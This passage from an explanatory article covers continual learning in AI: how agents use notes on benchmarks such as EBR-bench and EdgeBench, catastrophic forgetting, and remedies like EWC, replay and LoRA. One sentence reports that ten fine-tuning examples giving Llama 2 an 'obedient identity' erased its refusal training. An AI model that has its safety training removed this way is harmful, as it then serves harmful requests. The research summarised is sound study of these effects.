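The researchers give examples of agents learning the wrong lesson and of agents ignoring a good one. In the sales task, one agent twice gave a single result more weight than everything it had seen before. Eight rounds in, it decided that it had overpredicted sales of a bed frame in New York and changed its forecast to about 228 a year for the next five years. When its score slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it decided that it had underpredicted and forecast growth to 580 a year by 2040.

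In the survival task, an agent had reached the fifteenth of 20 medical studies and had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The current data lacked the variables needed to identify 28 of these groups. The agent had evidence on those variables from earlier studies but didn't use it. It decided that the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimates.

### Better notes from newer models

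The models in that comparison are now several releases old, and the leaderboard still lists only the original 12 systems. Snorkel AI reports that Anthropic used the benchmark when it released Claude Fable 5 in June, to show that Fable outperformed systems built on its Opus and Sonnet models.

Design Hub's *Why Prompting Isn't Enough*, a summary of an article by Lance Martin of Anthropic, describes how the models' notes differed. Sonnet 4.6 mostly recorded failures and guesses, such as that a price column might be called "prc" rather than "prc_usd", and rarely used them again. Opus 4.7 marked some of its notes as uncertain but usually verified less than a third of what needed checking. Fable 5 verified up to 73 percent and turned its findings into general rules. This is a second-hand account of a company comparing its own products, but the explanation makes sense, because an unchecked guess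 saved in notes can look like a fact when the model reads it later.

Anthropic also had its models play the card game *Slay the Spire* with and without saved files. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's, so a better model seems to make better use of the same storage.

Performance on long chains of tasks has been harder to improve. *MemoryArena* (2026) gives agents tasks spread over several sessions, where later steps depend on earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the memory system Letta completed 40 percent of the physics tasks but none of the shopping or travel tasks. Switching to Sonnet 4.6 from a weaker model raised scores only slightly and did not change the ranking of long context, memory systems and retrieval.

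### Practising a board game

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built its benchmark EBR-bench around a task whose lessons are harder to put into words than database facts. The benchmark uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness. The opening segment offers 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play. A model plays this segment over and over, unlike in ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize counts how many actions a model needs within a game. The model has a rulebook, a card lookup tool, a map and a directory for notes. The model is told that only its last few games count, so it can use the earlier ones to experiment.

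Epoch AI published the first results on 1 July 2026 in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played up to 30 games each, and their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an expert human's 20 objectives. Newer models scored better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

Much of the problem was fatigue, a mechanic that removes cards from the player's deck. The day in the game ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets roughly 15 rounds a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards a round. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds a day, because they pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that drained their decks.

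The models also tried few decks, and they couldn't write useful notes about decks they hadn't tried. Players choose a deck before each game, and the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest. There are 32 types of deck even on a coarse count, but the models kept returning to a few. The older GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of, which raised scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. The researchers called the effect modest, considering that they had given the models the answers. A later guide that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow had a larger effect, so the weak first result was partly due to how the first guide was written. The difference also suggests that the models were better at following precise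 instructions than at turning general advice into good play.

### People, an audit and one powerful card

Epoch AI's evidence about human play initially came from one experienced player. From mid-July to mid-August, the group paid 15 people $30 an hour to learn the game through a text interface similar to the models', and 13 finished. Players could earn a bonus for achieving at least 10 of the 21 objectives, a score the researchers labelled "better than AI". The highest human score so far is 21.

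Epoch AI hired an outside organisation, Generality Labs, to audit the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the auditors praised the game as a test but thought the set-up made it unnecessarily hard for models to show learning. They found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded irrelevant anecdotes rather than long-term strategies. They recommended making the agents reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before compaction. Epoch AI declined both suggestions because it wanted to measure whether models would maintain their notes without being told to. That is reasonable to measure, but it means a low score doesn't show how well a model could learn with better software around it.

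The auditors also wanted a way to isolate what the notes and summaries contributed. Epoch AI judged it impractical to turn them off entirely, since a model's history gets compacted several times in a single game. It instead compared ten-game runs with separate two-game runs, in which the model knew it had to score well immediately. The learning score is the better score from the last two games of the ten-game run minus the better score from the two-game run. At the time of the audit, models' learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero.

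GPT-6 Astra then scored far higher than earlier models, with the help of a card that let it bypass much of the fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without discovering everything it could do. In September Epoch AI banned the card, arguing that the benchmark should measure broad learning rather than whether a model can find "one weird trick". The top human player had used the same card, so Astra was hardly cheating, and finding such a card is a kind of learning. But a model can preserve that discovery by writing one sentence in a file, while a sentence is much less adequate for recording how to manage fatigue. Astra's published score comes from games without the card. The best models now score above the median human on average and sometimes match the top players.

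By October, learning scores had risen too. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from playing ten games instead of two, and other leading models gained between two and three. Repeated play with notes evidently helps these models. However, the two-game runs also allowed notes and compaction, so the score measures the benefit of more practice rather than of notes alone.

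These gains aren't directly comparable with people's. A person can't forget the game and start again with only two attempts, so Epoch AI calculated human learning as the better of the last two games minus the better of the first two in the same run. People knew their early games wouldn't count, and if they used those games to explore, their starting scores would be too low and their learning would be overstated. The researchers read the records and saw no one playing without trying to score well, which makes a large distortion less likely.

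### Twelve hours on the same problem

In July 2026, a week after Epoch AI reported flat scores, the Chinese technology company ByteDance published much more encouraging results. *EdgeBench* (2026), from its research team ByteDance Seed, has 134 tasks in science, software engineering, optimisation, professional work, mathematics and games, including *NetHack* and *Battle for Wesnoth*. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours. They can run unlimited tests of their own and submit their work to a hidden judge that returns scores or more detailed criticism. Between the two-hour and 12-hour marks, Claude Opus 4.8's average score rose from 39.0 to 51.3 out of 100, and GPT-5.5's rose from 36.8 to 48.4.

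The researchers found that the average score after t hours closely follows the formula

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and β controls how steep the rise is. If β were 1, an agent would reach 75 percent of S_max at three times t_mid and 90 percent at nine times t_mid. Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, so the exact formula matters less than the overall pattern, in which agents keep improving for hours with diminishing returns.

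However, S(t) records the best score so far, so an agent that learned nothing could still raise it by making many attempts and getting lucky. To test for this, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, both as one continuous run and as six separate two-hour attempts with everything wiped in between. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the best of the six fresh attempts averaged 36.1, so accumulated work and experience raised the average about seven points above what luck achieved.

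The feedback helped GPT-5.5 in one long run, where it had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of a gravitational wave. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 submissions, though only 27 of them raised it by at least a tenth of a point. Partway through, separate scores for each part of the analysis showed that its estimates of the source's motion were the weakest. The agent concentrated on those and made its largest gain.

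A model playing *Earthborne Rangers* gets much less help. It has to discover which objectives count, and a bad day might result from a poor deck, a careless move 20 turns earlier or an unlucky draw, so even a careful player could write down the wrong cause. Each game also starts from the beginning, and only the player's knowledge carries over. An agent on EdgeBench can keep a working program and improve it, so its progress is saved in the file even if the model has no memory of how it got there. EdgeBench's continuous runs kept both the files and the history of feedback, so they can't show how much of the seven points came from lessons and how much from saved work.

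Notes and files also didn't fully replace the original text. On 42 EdgeBench tasks, Opus 4.8 did better with a context window of a million tokens than with 200,000, though it had the same files in both cases. The advantage was 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. But keeping more text didn't help every model. On EBR-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the software compacted its history at 250,000 tokens instead of waiting until the window was nearly full, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

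### From one task to the next

EdgeBench measures improvement on a single problem. More recently, in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience with one research problem helps with the next. They gave five agents sequences of small machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. The agents either kept their conversation and files from earlier problems or started afresh every time.

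Agents that kept their history found good solutions sooner than those that did not. A quarter of the way through the time limit, they led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. The researchers also gave agents relevant written insights, insights shuffled between tasks, or none. Relevant insights changed where the agents started and what they tried, but did not reliably improve the final result.

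Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. Saving time is also useful in itself, and a person who has done a job before may likewise finish sooner without doing it better. Still, the agents had the relevant lesson and acted on it, but often got the same result they would have without it. Qin and colleagues cite AgentCL, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues with controlled sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks, as further reason not to assume that keeping experience always helps.

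### What a note can hold

Notes work best for facts or rules that someone can state in full, such as the melting point of Zorvathine. A note that electronics prices are in cents saves queries every time the fact is needed.

Skill is harder to store because much of it is judging which rule matters at the moment. An expert's general advice about *Earthborne Rangers* did not make the models play like experts. The step-by-step guide helped more, but a player who follows a list of moves needs less judgment and may not know what to do when the situation changes. The gains of Opus 5.5 are the best evidence that a model's own notes can hold something more flexible. Those notes may contain better tactics or just the locations of objectives. One way to find out would be to give them to a fresh copy of the model in the later part of the game's 20-to-25-day campaign, which Epoch AI does not yet test.

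Notes may be least effective at producing conceptual change. A child who understands that living things take in energy can apply this to a cactus without being reminded of the lesson. A model can save the same idea in a note, but the note affects only tasks where it is loaded into the context window. On other tasks, the model uses the concepts it had before. Asawa and colleagues' agents had trouble even with smaller revisions and often kept early mistakes after receiving feedback that their answers were wrong.

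People can at least inspect and correct notes. If the chemist turns out to be wrong about Zorvathine, anyone with access to the file can delete the claim. But by then the model may have written other notes based on it, such as a rule to store all Zorvathine parts in a heated room. Unless those notes record the claim they were based on, as Doyle's truth maintenance system would have required, they will stay in the file and the laboratory will keep heating the room.

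## Why new training overwrites old knowledge

A note helps a model only while it is in the context window, whereas a lesson trained into the weights could help everywhere. But the same weights hold everything else the model knows, so training it on Zorvathine can make it worse at French or arithmetic, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

### Two tasks and two weights

A model with two weights can show how this happens. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 1. Both weights start at 0. Training raises w₁ to 1 but doesn't change w₂, because w₂ is multiplied by 0 and has no effect on the output.

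In task B the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 0, but the model answers 1 + 0 = 1. Both weights affect this answer equally, so gradient descent lowers them by equal amounts until they add up to zero, at (0.5, −0.5). The model now gets B right, but its answer to A has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The training on B didn't measure the answer to A, so the growing error on A didn't stop w₁ from moving.

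The model could have done both tasks, since the weights (1, −1) give 1 for A and 0 for B. Training converges on these weights if it alternates between the tasks. Suppose each turn continues until the model gets that turn's task right. From (0.5, −0.5), a turn on A leads to (1, −0.5), a turn on B to (0.75, −0.75), and another on A to (1, −0.75). The error on A after each turn on B halves every round, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. Pretraining works in a similar way, because it mixes text about many subjects and returns to each one before long.

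How much a training step on B disturbs A depends on the overlap between their inputs, which is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. If B's input had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and training on B would not have affected A. In a large network, the relevant overlap is between the two tasks' gradients, the directions in which training on each task changes the weights.

### Sums, lists and the hippocampus

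Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right, and then trained it on sums involving two. After a single round of the new sums, it could no longer do the old ones properly. It even got worse at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets. They also used the network to repeat a 1959 memory experiment in which people learned one list of paired items and then a second list with the same cues but different answers. After the same amount of training on the second list, people still got about 50 percent of the first list right, but the network got almost none.

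Children who can add one don't lose that skill when they learn to add two. In 1995, James McClelland and colleagues proposed the theory of complementary learning systems to explain this. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores an experience quickly. The cortex learns slowly as the hippocampus replays the memory mixed in with other experiences, much like the alternating turns on A and B. A child told about Zorvathine could remember the conversation at once and work it into a general idea of metals over the following weeks. A released model's context window and notes are roughly equivalent to the fast system, but usually nothing gradually transfers their contents to its weights.

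### Protecting the weights that matter

The brain may also protect old skills directly. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow stronger and stay that way for months, and if researchers erase the enlarged connections, the mouse forgets the skill. This inspired elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. While the network trains on task B, it minimises

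L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary penalty for mistakes on B, θᵢ is a weight, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value after task A. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's outputs on A are to that weight. It is as if a spring pulled each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs for weights that matter more to A. The number λ scales the stiffness of all the springs.

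In the two-weight model, the answer to A changes one for one with w₁ and not at all with w₂, so F is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. With half the squared error as the penalty for mistakes, the total is

½(w₁ + w₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)²

The two terms are both zero only at (1, −1), so training ends there for any λ above zero. At first w₁ drops slightly, then its spring pulls it back while w₂ falls to −1. With equal springs on both weights, training would reach a compromise that gets both tasks wrong, as the table shows for λ = 1.

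| Training | Final weights | Answer to A (should be 1) | Answer to B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| A, then B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, then B with equal springs | (0.67, −0.33) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A, then B with EWC | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| A and B alternating | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks that learned to read handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Holding every connection in place equally firmly preserved much of the network's skill at the old task but left too little freedom to learn the new one, while EWC allowed both. They also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn and scored each game up to one point, with one point meaning human-level play. The network learned to play several games with EWC, but without it never learned more than one at a time, and its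 total score stayed below one.

The method has to estimate F for each old task and store it along with the old weights, which takes a lot of computation and memory for a model with billions of weights. It also treats the weights separately, although a change in one can cancel out a change in another. EWC can also hold back new learning. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) trained large pretrained models to control simulated robot arms on one task after another. On one set of tasks, the robots succeeded 66 percent of the time with EWC and 81 percent of the time with no protection against forgetting.

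EWC also has trouble when a new lesson contradicts an old one. Suppose the model has learned to answer 1 to the input (1, 0) and is then taught that the correct answer is 0. With λ = 1, EWC settles on 0.5, which matches neither lesson. The method can't distinguish beliefs that the new lesson should replace from those it should leave alone. In Zorvathine's case, it might protect the general rule about metals so well that the model never learns the exception.

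### Replaying old examples

Replay mixes old examples into the new training, as in the alternating turns on A and B. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how much old text a language model needs to limit forgetting. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text, including emails, legal documents and mathematics problems, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary web text. When old pretraining text made up one percent of the fine-tuning mixture, the models forgot little and learned the new material as well as they did without it.

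In the formula they fitted to these results, forgetting grows in proportion to

D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α

where D is the amount of new text, N is the number of weights, p is the fraction of old text in the mixture, and α, β and B depend on the subject. Replay therefore reduces forgetting as much as making the model 1 + Bp times larger would. For scientific papers B was 544, so one percent of old text was equivalent to a model 6.4 times the size, and this part of the forgetting fell by about three-quarters. For mathematics problems it fell by more than 95 percent.

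Developers already use replay when they continue pretraining on new text. According to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, a 2026 overview, this can work as well as retraining on all the old and new data if they replay a small fraction of the old data and raise the learning rate, then lower it again. Researchers have confirmed this for models with up to 10 billion weights.

The main drawback is that someone has to keep the old examples. Storage grows with the number of tasks, and privacy rules may forbid keeping what users wrote. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model often can't get the original training data. It can have a model generate substitute examples, but these will repeat any mistakes the model makes.

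### Changing fewer weights

Developers can also limit what the new training can change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a large grid of weights W₀ and adds the product of two thin grids, B and A, so the model uses W₀ + BA. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so training adjusts only about 262,000 numbers. The developer can store these numbers separately and remove them if the lesson turns out wrong.

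These methods also leave the model less room to learn. Bethune and colleagues avoided them because earlier research had found that they usually fit new text less well than training every weight. The low rank may not be what protects old knowledge, either. Hu and colleagues tried LoRA with a rank of 512, which changed the robot model in about as many independent directions per layer, on average, as full fine-tuning did. Success on earlier tasks still fell by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 40.9 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had altered some layers far more than others, which may have caused the larger drop.

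A sparse update changes only some of the weights, and its effect depends heavily on which ones. If training on B can change only w₂, the two-weight model goes straight to (1, −1). If it can change only w₁, the weights become (0, 0) and the answer to A drops to zero, which is worse than the result of training both weights.

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify the weights that move most during each task, then penalise later training for moving them. They trained a model on a sequence of five tasks involving images, such as medical questions and financial charts. Its average accuracy was 69.7 percent just after it learned each task and 67.3 percent after all five. Without the penalty, accuracy fell from 70.1 to 55.9 percent. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped. The method adds little computation, but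 the set of protected weights grows with every task, so a long enough sequence could leave too few free to learn new ones.

### Networks that stop learning

Old training can also make it harder for a network to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues call this "loss of plasticity" (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, 2024). Their coauthor Richard Sutton wants AI systems to keep learning for as long as they are in use.

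Researchers gave networks thousands of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 pictures and tested it on 200 others. The tasks didn't get harder and the researchers never tested old ones, so a falling score could only mean that the network was getting worse at learning. Well-tuned networks got up to 88 percent right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or worse.

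In another experiment the network learned to recognise 5 kinds of picture, then 10, and so on up to 100, while still being trained on the old ones. At first its earlier training gave it an advantage over a new network trained on the same pictures. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the networks had gone dormant, meaning they almost never produced any output. Others duplicated each other, and in many cases the weights had grown large. A new network has small random weights, which give gradient descent many different starting points to build on, but the network loses this variety over long training.

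Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding variety. It scores each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent examples. Periodically, it gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement doesn't disturb the network's answers. It then protects the new unit from replacement for a while, so that the unit has time to become useful. In a layer of 512 units, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates. This was enough to prevent the loss in both picture experiments. A penalty on large weights also worked well on the pairs of pictures.

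Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, discusses later work on plasticity in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026). Common techniques such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, and layer normalization, which rescales the units' outputs, can greatly reduce the loss of plasticity, though Dohare and colleagues had found that some kinds of normalization made it worse. Some researchers think the loss comes from switching abruptly between artificial tasks, and that networks would stay adaptable if their surroundings changed gradually.

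That can't be the whole explanation. Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant to walk on a surface that never changed. It improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and by 20 million steps it was failing every time. However, when the ant changes how it walks, it also changes the data it learns from, so the network's task wasn't perfectly constant.

Large language models go through only a few stages of training, and Dohare and colleagues say that a small number of tasks may cause no loss of plasticity. They lacked the resources to repeat their experiments on language models. Among the simple networks they tested, larger ones lost less plasticity, but even the largest lost some.

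### Whether larger models forget less

Much of the early research on forgetting used small networks that started from random weights. Lampinen argues that larger networks and pretraining have since made interference a much smaller problem. Language models go through several very different stages of training, and they wouldn't be much use if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one.

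Size might help preserve old knowledge partly because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost certain to be nearly at right angles, so a training step that helps with one task has little overlap with a step that helps with another. Hu and colleagues measured how much the gradient from a new robot task overlapped with directions that mattered to earlier training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.02 in a large model and 0.16 in one with 12 million weights.

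*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains why larger networks are better at learning rare tasks. Once a large network has learned its common tasks, it makes few mistakes on them, so they produce only weak gradients that barely change its other knowledge. A small network never finishes learning the common tasks, and their gradients keep overwriting everything else. The researchers withheld a rare task from simple networks for 1,280 training steps, brought it back briefly and repeated the cycle. Small networks learned the task each time but lost it before it returned, while larger ones kept some of it and built on that. When the researchers mixed invented tasks into the pretraining text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights, only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. A fact about one odd metal in a vast amount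 of text about ordinary metals is much like one of these rare tasks.

Other results on model size are mixed. Bethune and colleagues also found that small models forgot more, but Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, cite a study of models with 1 to 7 billion weights in which forgetting got worse with size. The larger models may have forgotten more because they knew more to begin with. *CapTrack* (2026), which tested many abilities after further training, found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting.

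The evidence that pretraining reduces forgetting is stronger. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) found that pretrained networks forgot much less than networks that started from random weights, though they forgot more when the new tasks were varied. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) describes one explanation, that pretraining leaves the weights in a flatter region, where small changes to them do less harm. In support of this, *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a pretraining method designed to find flat regions produces models that forget less than others that learn a new task equally well.

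### Knowledge a model can't get at

A model that stops answering correctly may still have the knowledge in its weights. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this with 200,000 invented people, each with details such as a birthday, university and employer. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 of them, then taught it to answer questions about the same people. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 training steps.

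The researchers then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It got about 96 percent right, even when the retraining came after it had finished training on the new people. Practising different questions couldn't have brought back lost facts, so the model had kept most of the facts but lost the ability to use them to answer questions. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting.

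Most of the damage seemed to start in the lower layers, which process the text first. Freezing them during the new training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 percent, while other methods that stored no old data reached at most 22 percent. Even 44 percent is far below 96 percent, so preventing the problem was harder than repairing it. Until the model is repaired, a user who asks an old question will probably get a wrong answer.

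New training can also overwrite a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Ten examples that taught Llama 2 a new, obedient identity reduced its score on a safety test from 100 percent to zero. Training on ten examples of refusals then brought the score back to about 99 percent.

### Training on the model's own answers

The source of the training examples also affects forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers from another source, while on-policy reinforcement learning uses answers the model writes itself during training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on mathematics, science questions, software tool use and a robot task. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare ones that had learned the new task equally well. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old abilities, while those trained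 with supervised fine-tuning lost a good deal.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability the original model gave to an answer y, π(y) is the new model's probability, and the sum covers all possible answers. Suppose a question has two right answers, and the original model gives one of them 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. If the new model keeps those percentages, the divergence is zero. If it reverses them, it is just as correct, but the divergence is about 1.76.

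The researchers tested this idea in a small experiment. A network looked at handwritten digits and had to name any even digit if the one shown was even, and any odd digit if it was odd. Reinforcement learning accepted whichever correct answer the network already preferred, while supervised training required an arbitrarily chosen one. The divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in how much the networks forgot about a separate task, recognising clothes. In language models it accounted for 71 percent. When the researchers chose supervised answers that stayed as close as possible to the network's own, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the answers the network trains on, and supervised training can gain the same advantage with the right answers.

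Some papers find that distance explains less. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes a small test, using another measure of distance, in which two methods moved a model almost equally far, but one preserved 83 percent of its earlier performance and the other 95 percent. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests that imitation does extra harm because the model also copies the style of the answers, which can shift its judgment of which answers are right. The paper shows this mathematically, but only for a very simple model.

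Reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting. Luo and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had used tasks too familiar to the models, so they chose recent ones. By the end of the sequence of tasks, reinforcement learning without their penalty had lost 14 points of accuracy, compared with 22 for supervised training. They point out that keeping a model close to its original answers on a new task guarantees little about old tasks unless the tasks are similar.

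Hu and colleagues kept forgetting in robots below 2 percentage points by training a large pretrained model with reinforcement learning and LoRA. Replacing reinforcement learning with supervised training raised forgetting to 78.7 points on one set of tasks. Forgetting was also severe with reinforcement learning but without LoRA.

Reinforcement learning is also poorly suited to teaching Zorvathine's melting point, because it can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces. A model whose training data never mentioned the metal will hardly ever produce the answer that it melts when cooled. Reinforcement learning rarely teaches a model anything it was very unlikely to produce already, which is part of the reason it disturbs so little existing knowledge.

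### Making old lessons help with new ones

Keeping old knowledge is useful partly because it can make new learning easier. Suppose task C has the input (0, 1) and the right answer is −1. Nobody has trained the two-weight model on C, but the weights (1, −1) already get it right, because subtracting A's input and answer from B's gives C's. With the weights (0.5, −0.5), the model has half forgotten A and answers −0.5 on C.

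Researchers call it transfer when learning one thing helps with another. Lampinen considers transfer a harder problem than forgetting, now that large models forget less. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster (forward transfer) and may come to understand the earlier ones better (backward transfer). Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they can't reliably learn a whole new field as efficiently as one would expect from so much training. They often learn a new task well within a conversation, but there is no general method for carrying what they learned into later ones.

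Lampinen doesn't measure how far models fall short, and models do show some transfer. Hu and colleagues' robots improved by 3 to 6 percentage points on tasks they had never trained on, though these were similar to the training tasks and took place in the same simulated settings. Someone who understands why Zorvathine melts in the cold should learn about a second such metal more quickly, and might also reconsider what they thought they knew about melting. A model could retain every fact about the first metal without doing either.

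Lampinen sees two ways forward. Combining existing methods might be enough. A model could write notes, retrieve them when needed and later train on them, and the main obstacle would be the cost of updating the weights often or separately for each user. Alternatively, the sharp division between the context window and the weights might be the problem. In the brain, connections change over periods ranging from milliseconds to a lifetime, and memories of events can be useful within a minute or after many years. Lampinen suggests that AI systems may need several kinds of learning that work together over all these timescales. Lampinen also doubts that every goal requires continual learning, because models already seem to have produced new mathematical insights without it.

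## Training an explanation into the weights

Suppose a developer decides that the user was right about Zorvathine and wants every copy of the model to include this information. The obvious method is to fine-tune the model on the user's sentence until it can produce the sentence unaided. The model usually learns to recite the sentence this way, but often can't use the information in it. How well it can use the information depends largely on what other text the developer includes in the training.

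### Twenty facts in a row

O'Neill and colleagues, who invented Zorvathine, taught small open Qwen3 models twenty made-up facts. Their main model had 4 billion weights. They trained a LoRA add-on for each fact and merged it into the model before training the next, so each new add-on was trained on a model that the earlier facts had already changed.

Some models trained on the same statement repeated in two fixed formats. Others trained on 24 varied examples: rewordings of the fact, questions about it with answers, descriptions of situations where it mattered, and contrasts with the ordinary rule.

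The researchers then tested the model on five types of question that had not appeared in training. Recall and paraphrase questions require only the fact. Application questions require the model to use the fact, for example to work out how to make solid Zorvathine liquid. Composition questions require the model to combine it with another fact, as in the question about the liquid nitrogen vessel. Counterfactual questions are about how Zorvathine differs from an ordinary metal.

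Two other language models graded the answers. Strict grading requires the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepts an answer that states the relevant fact without answering the question. For example, answering the vessel question with only the fact that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C passes lenient grading but fails strict grading. The gap between the two scores therefore measures how often a model can state the relevant fact but fails to use it.

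After a single lesson, the gap was 26 to 28 percentage points for models trained on repeated statements and 3 to 4 points for models trained on varied examples. Eight times as much repetition did not reliably improve answers to the harder questions. The gap shrank from 27.4 to 5.4 points even when the varied examples included no worked applications, only 24 different prompts that asked for the fact or restated it.

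After all twenty lessons, the researchers tested the models on the first nineteen facts, grading strictly and leaving out the counterfactual questions. Models trained on repeated statements got 1 percent right, while those trained on varied examples got 46 percent. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 percent.

To find out what protected the earlier facts, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, choosing the type of training separately for the first fact and the later ones. They repeated this with 24 different first facts. The table gives strict accuracy on the first fact after training on all eleven.

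| Training on the first fact | Later facts as repeated statements (%) | Later facts as varied examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Retention depended almost entirely on how the researchers taught the later facts. Even after very good training on Zorvathine, a model could forget what it had learned if the developer taught the next fact badly.

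One possible reason is that repeating a sentence moves the weights further than the same number of steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. The researchers did not control for the size of the change. They tried to make the updates for different facts overlap less, but accuracy rose only from 44.4 to 46.7 percent, too little to count as an improvement. The overlap was already under one percent, so there was little to remove.

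The models retained some of what they seemed to have forgotten. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact. The researchers compared the probability the model then assigned to the original statement with the probability it had assigned just after the lesson. In the median case, 69 percent of the increase in log-probability that the lesson had produced remained. More than two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later, so the newer lessons seem to have interfered with the older ones. This resembles the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues found with invented people, but O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the lost answers.

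After twenty lessons with varied examples, the models got about 46 percent of the application and composition questions right from memory and 77 percent when the researchers put the fact back in the prompt, both under strict grading. This comparison is fairer than setting the 46 percent against the original model's 91 percent with the fact in its prompt, which was graded leniently. The prompt had a clear advantage even though the lessons had damaged the models in other ways, lowering their average score on a small set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions from 81.0 to 62.3 percent.

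### Facts that only work forwards

A model may remember a fact perfectly but be able to recall it in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on sentences about fictional celebrities, such as one naming Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". According to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when a prompt began with the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

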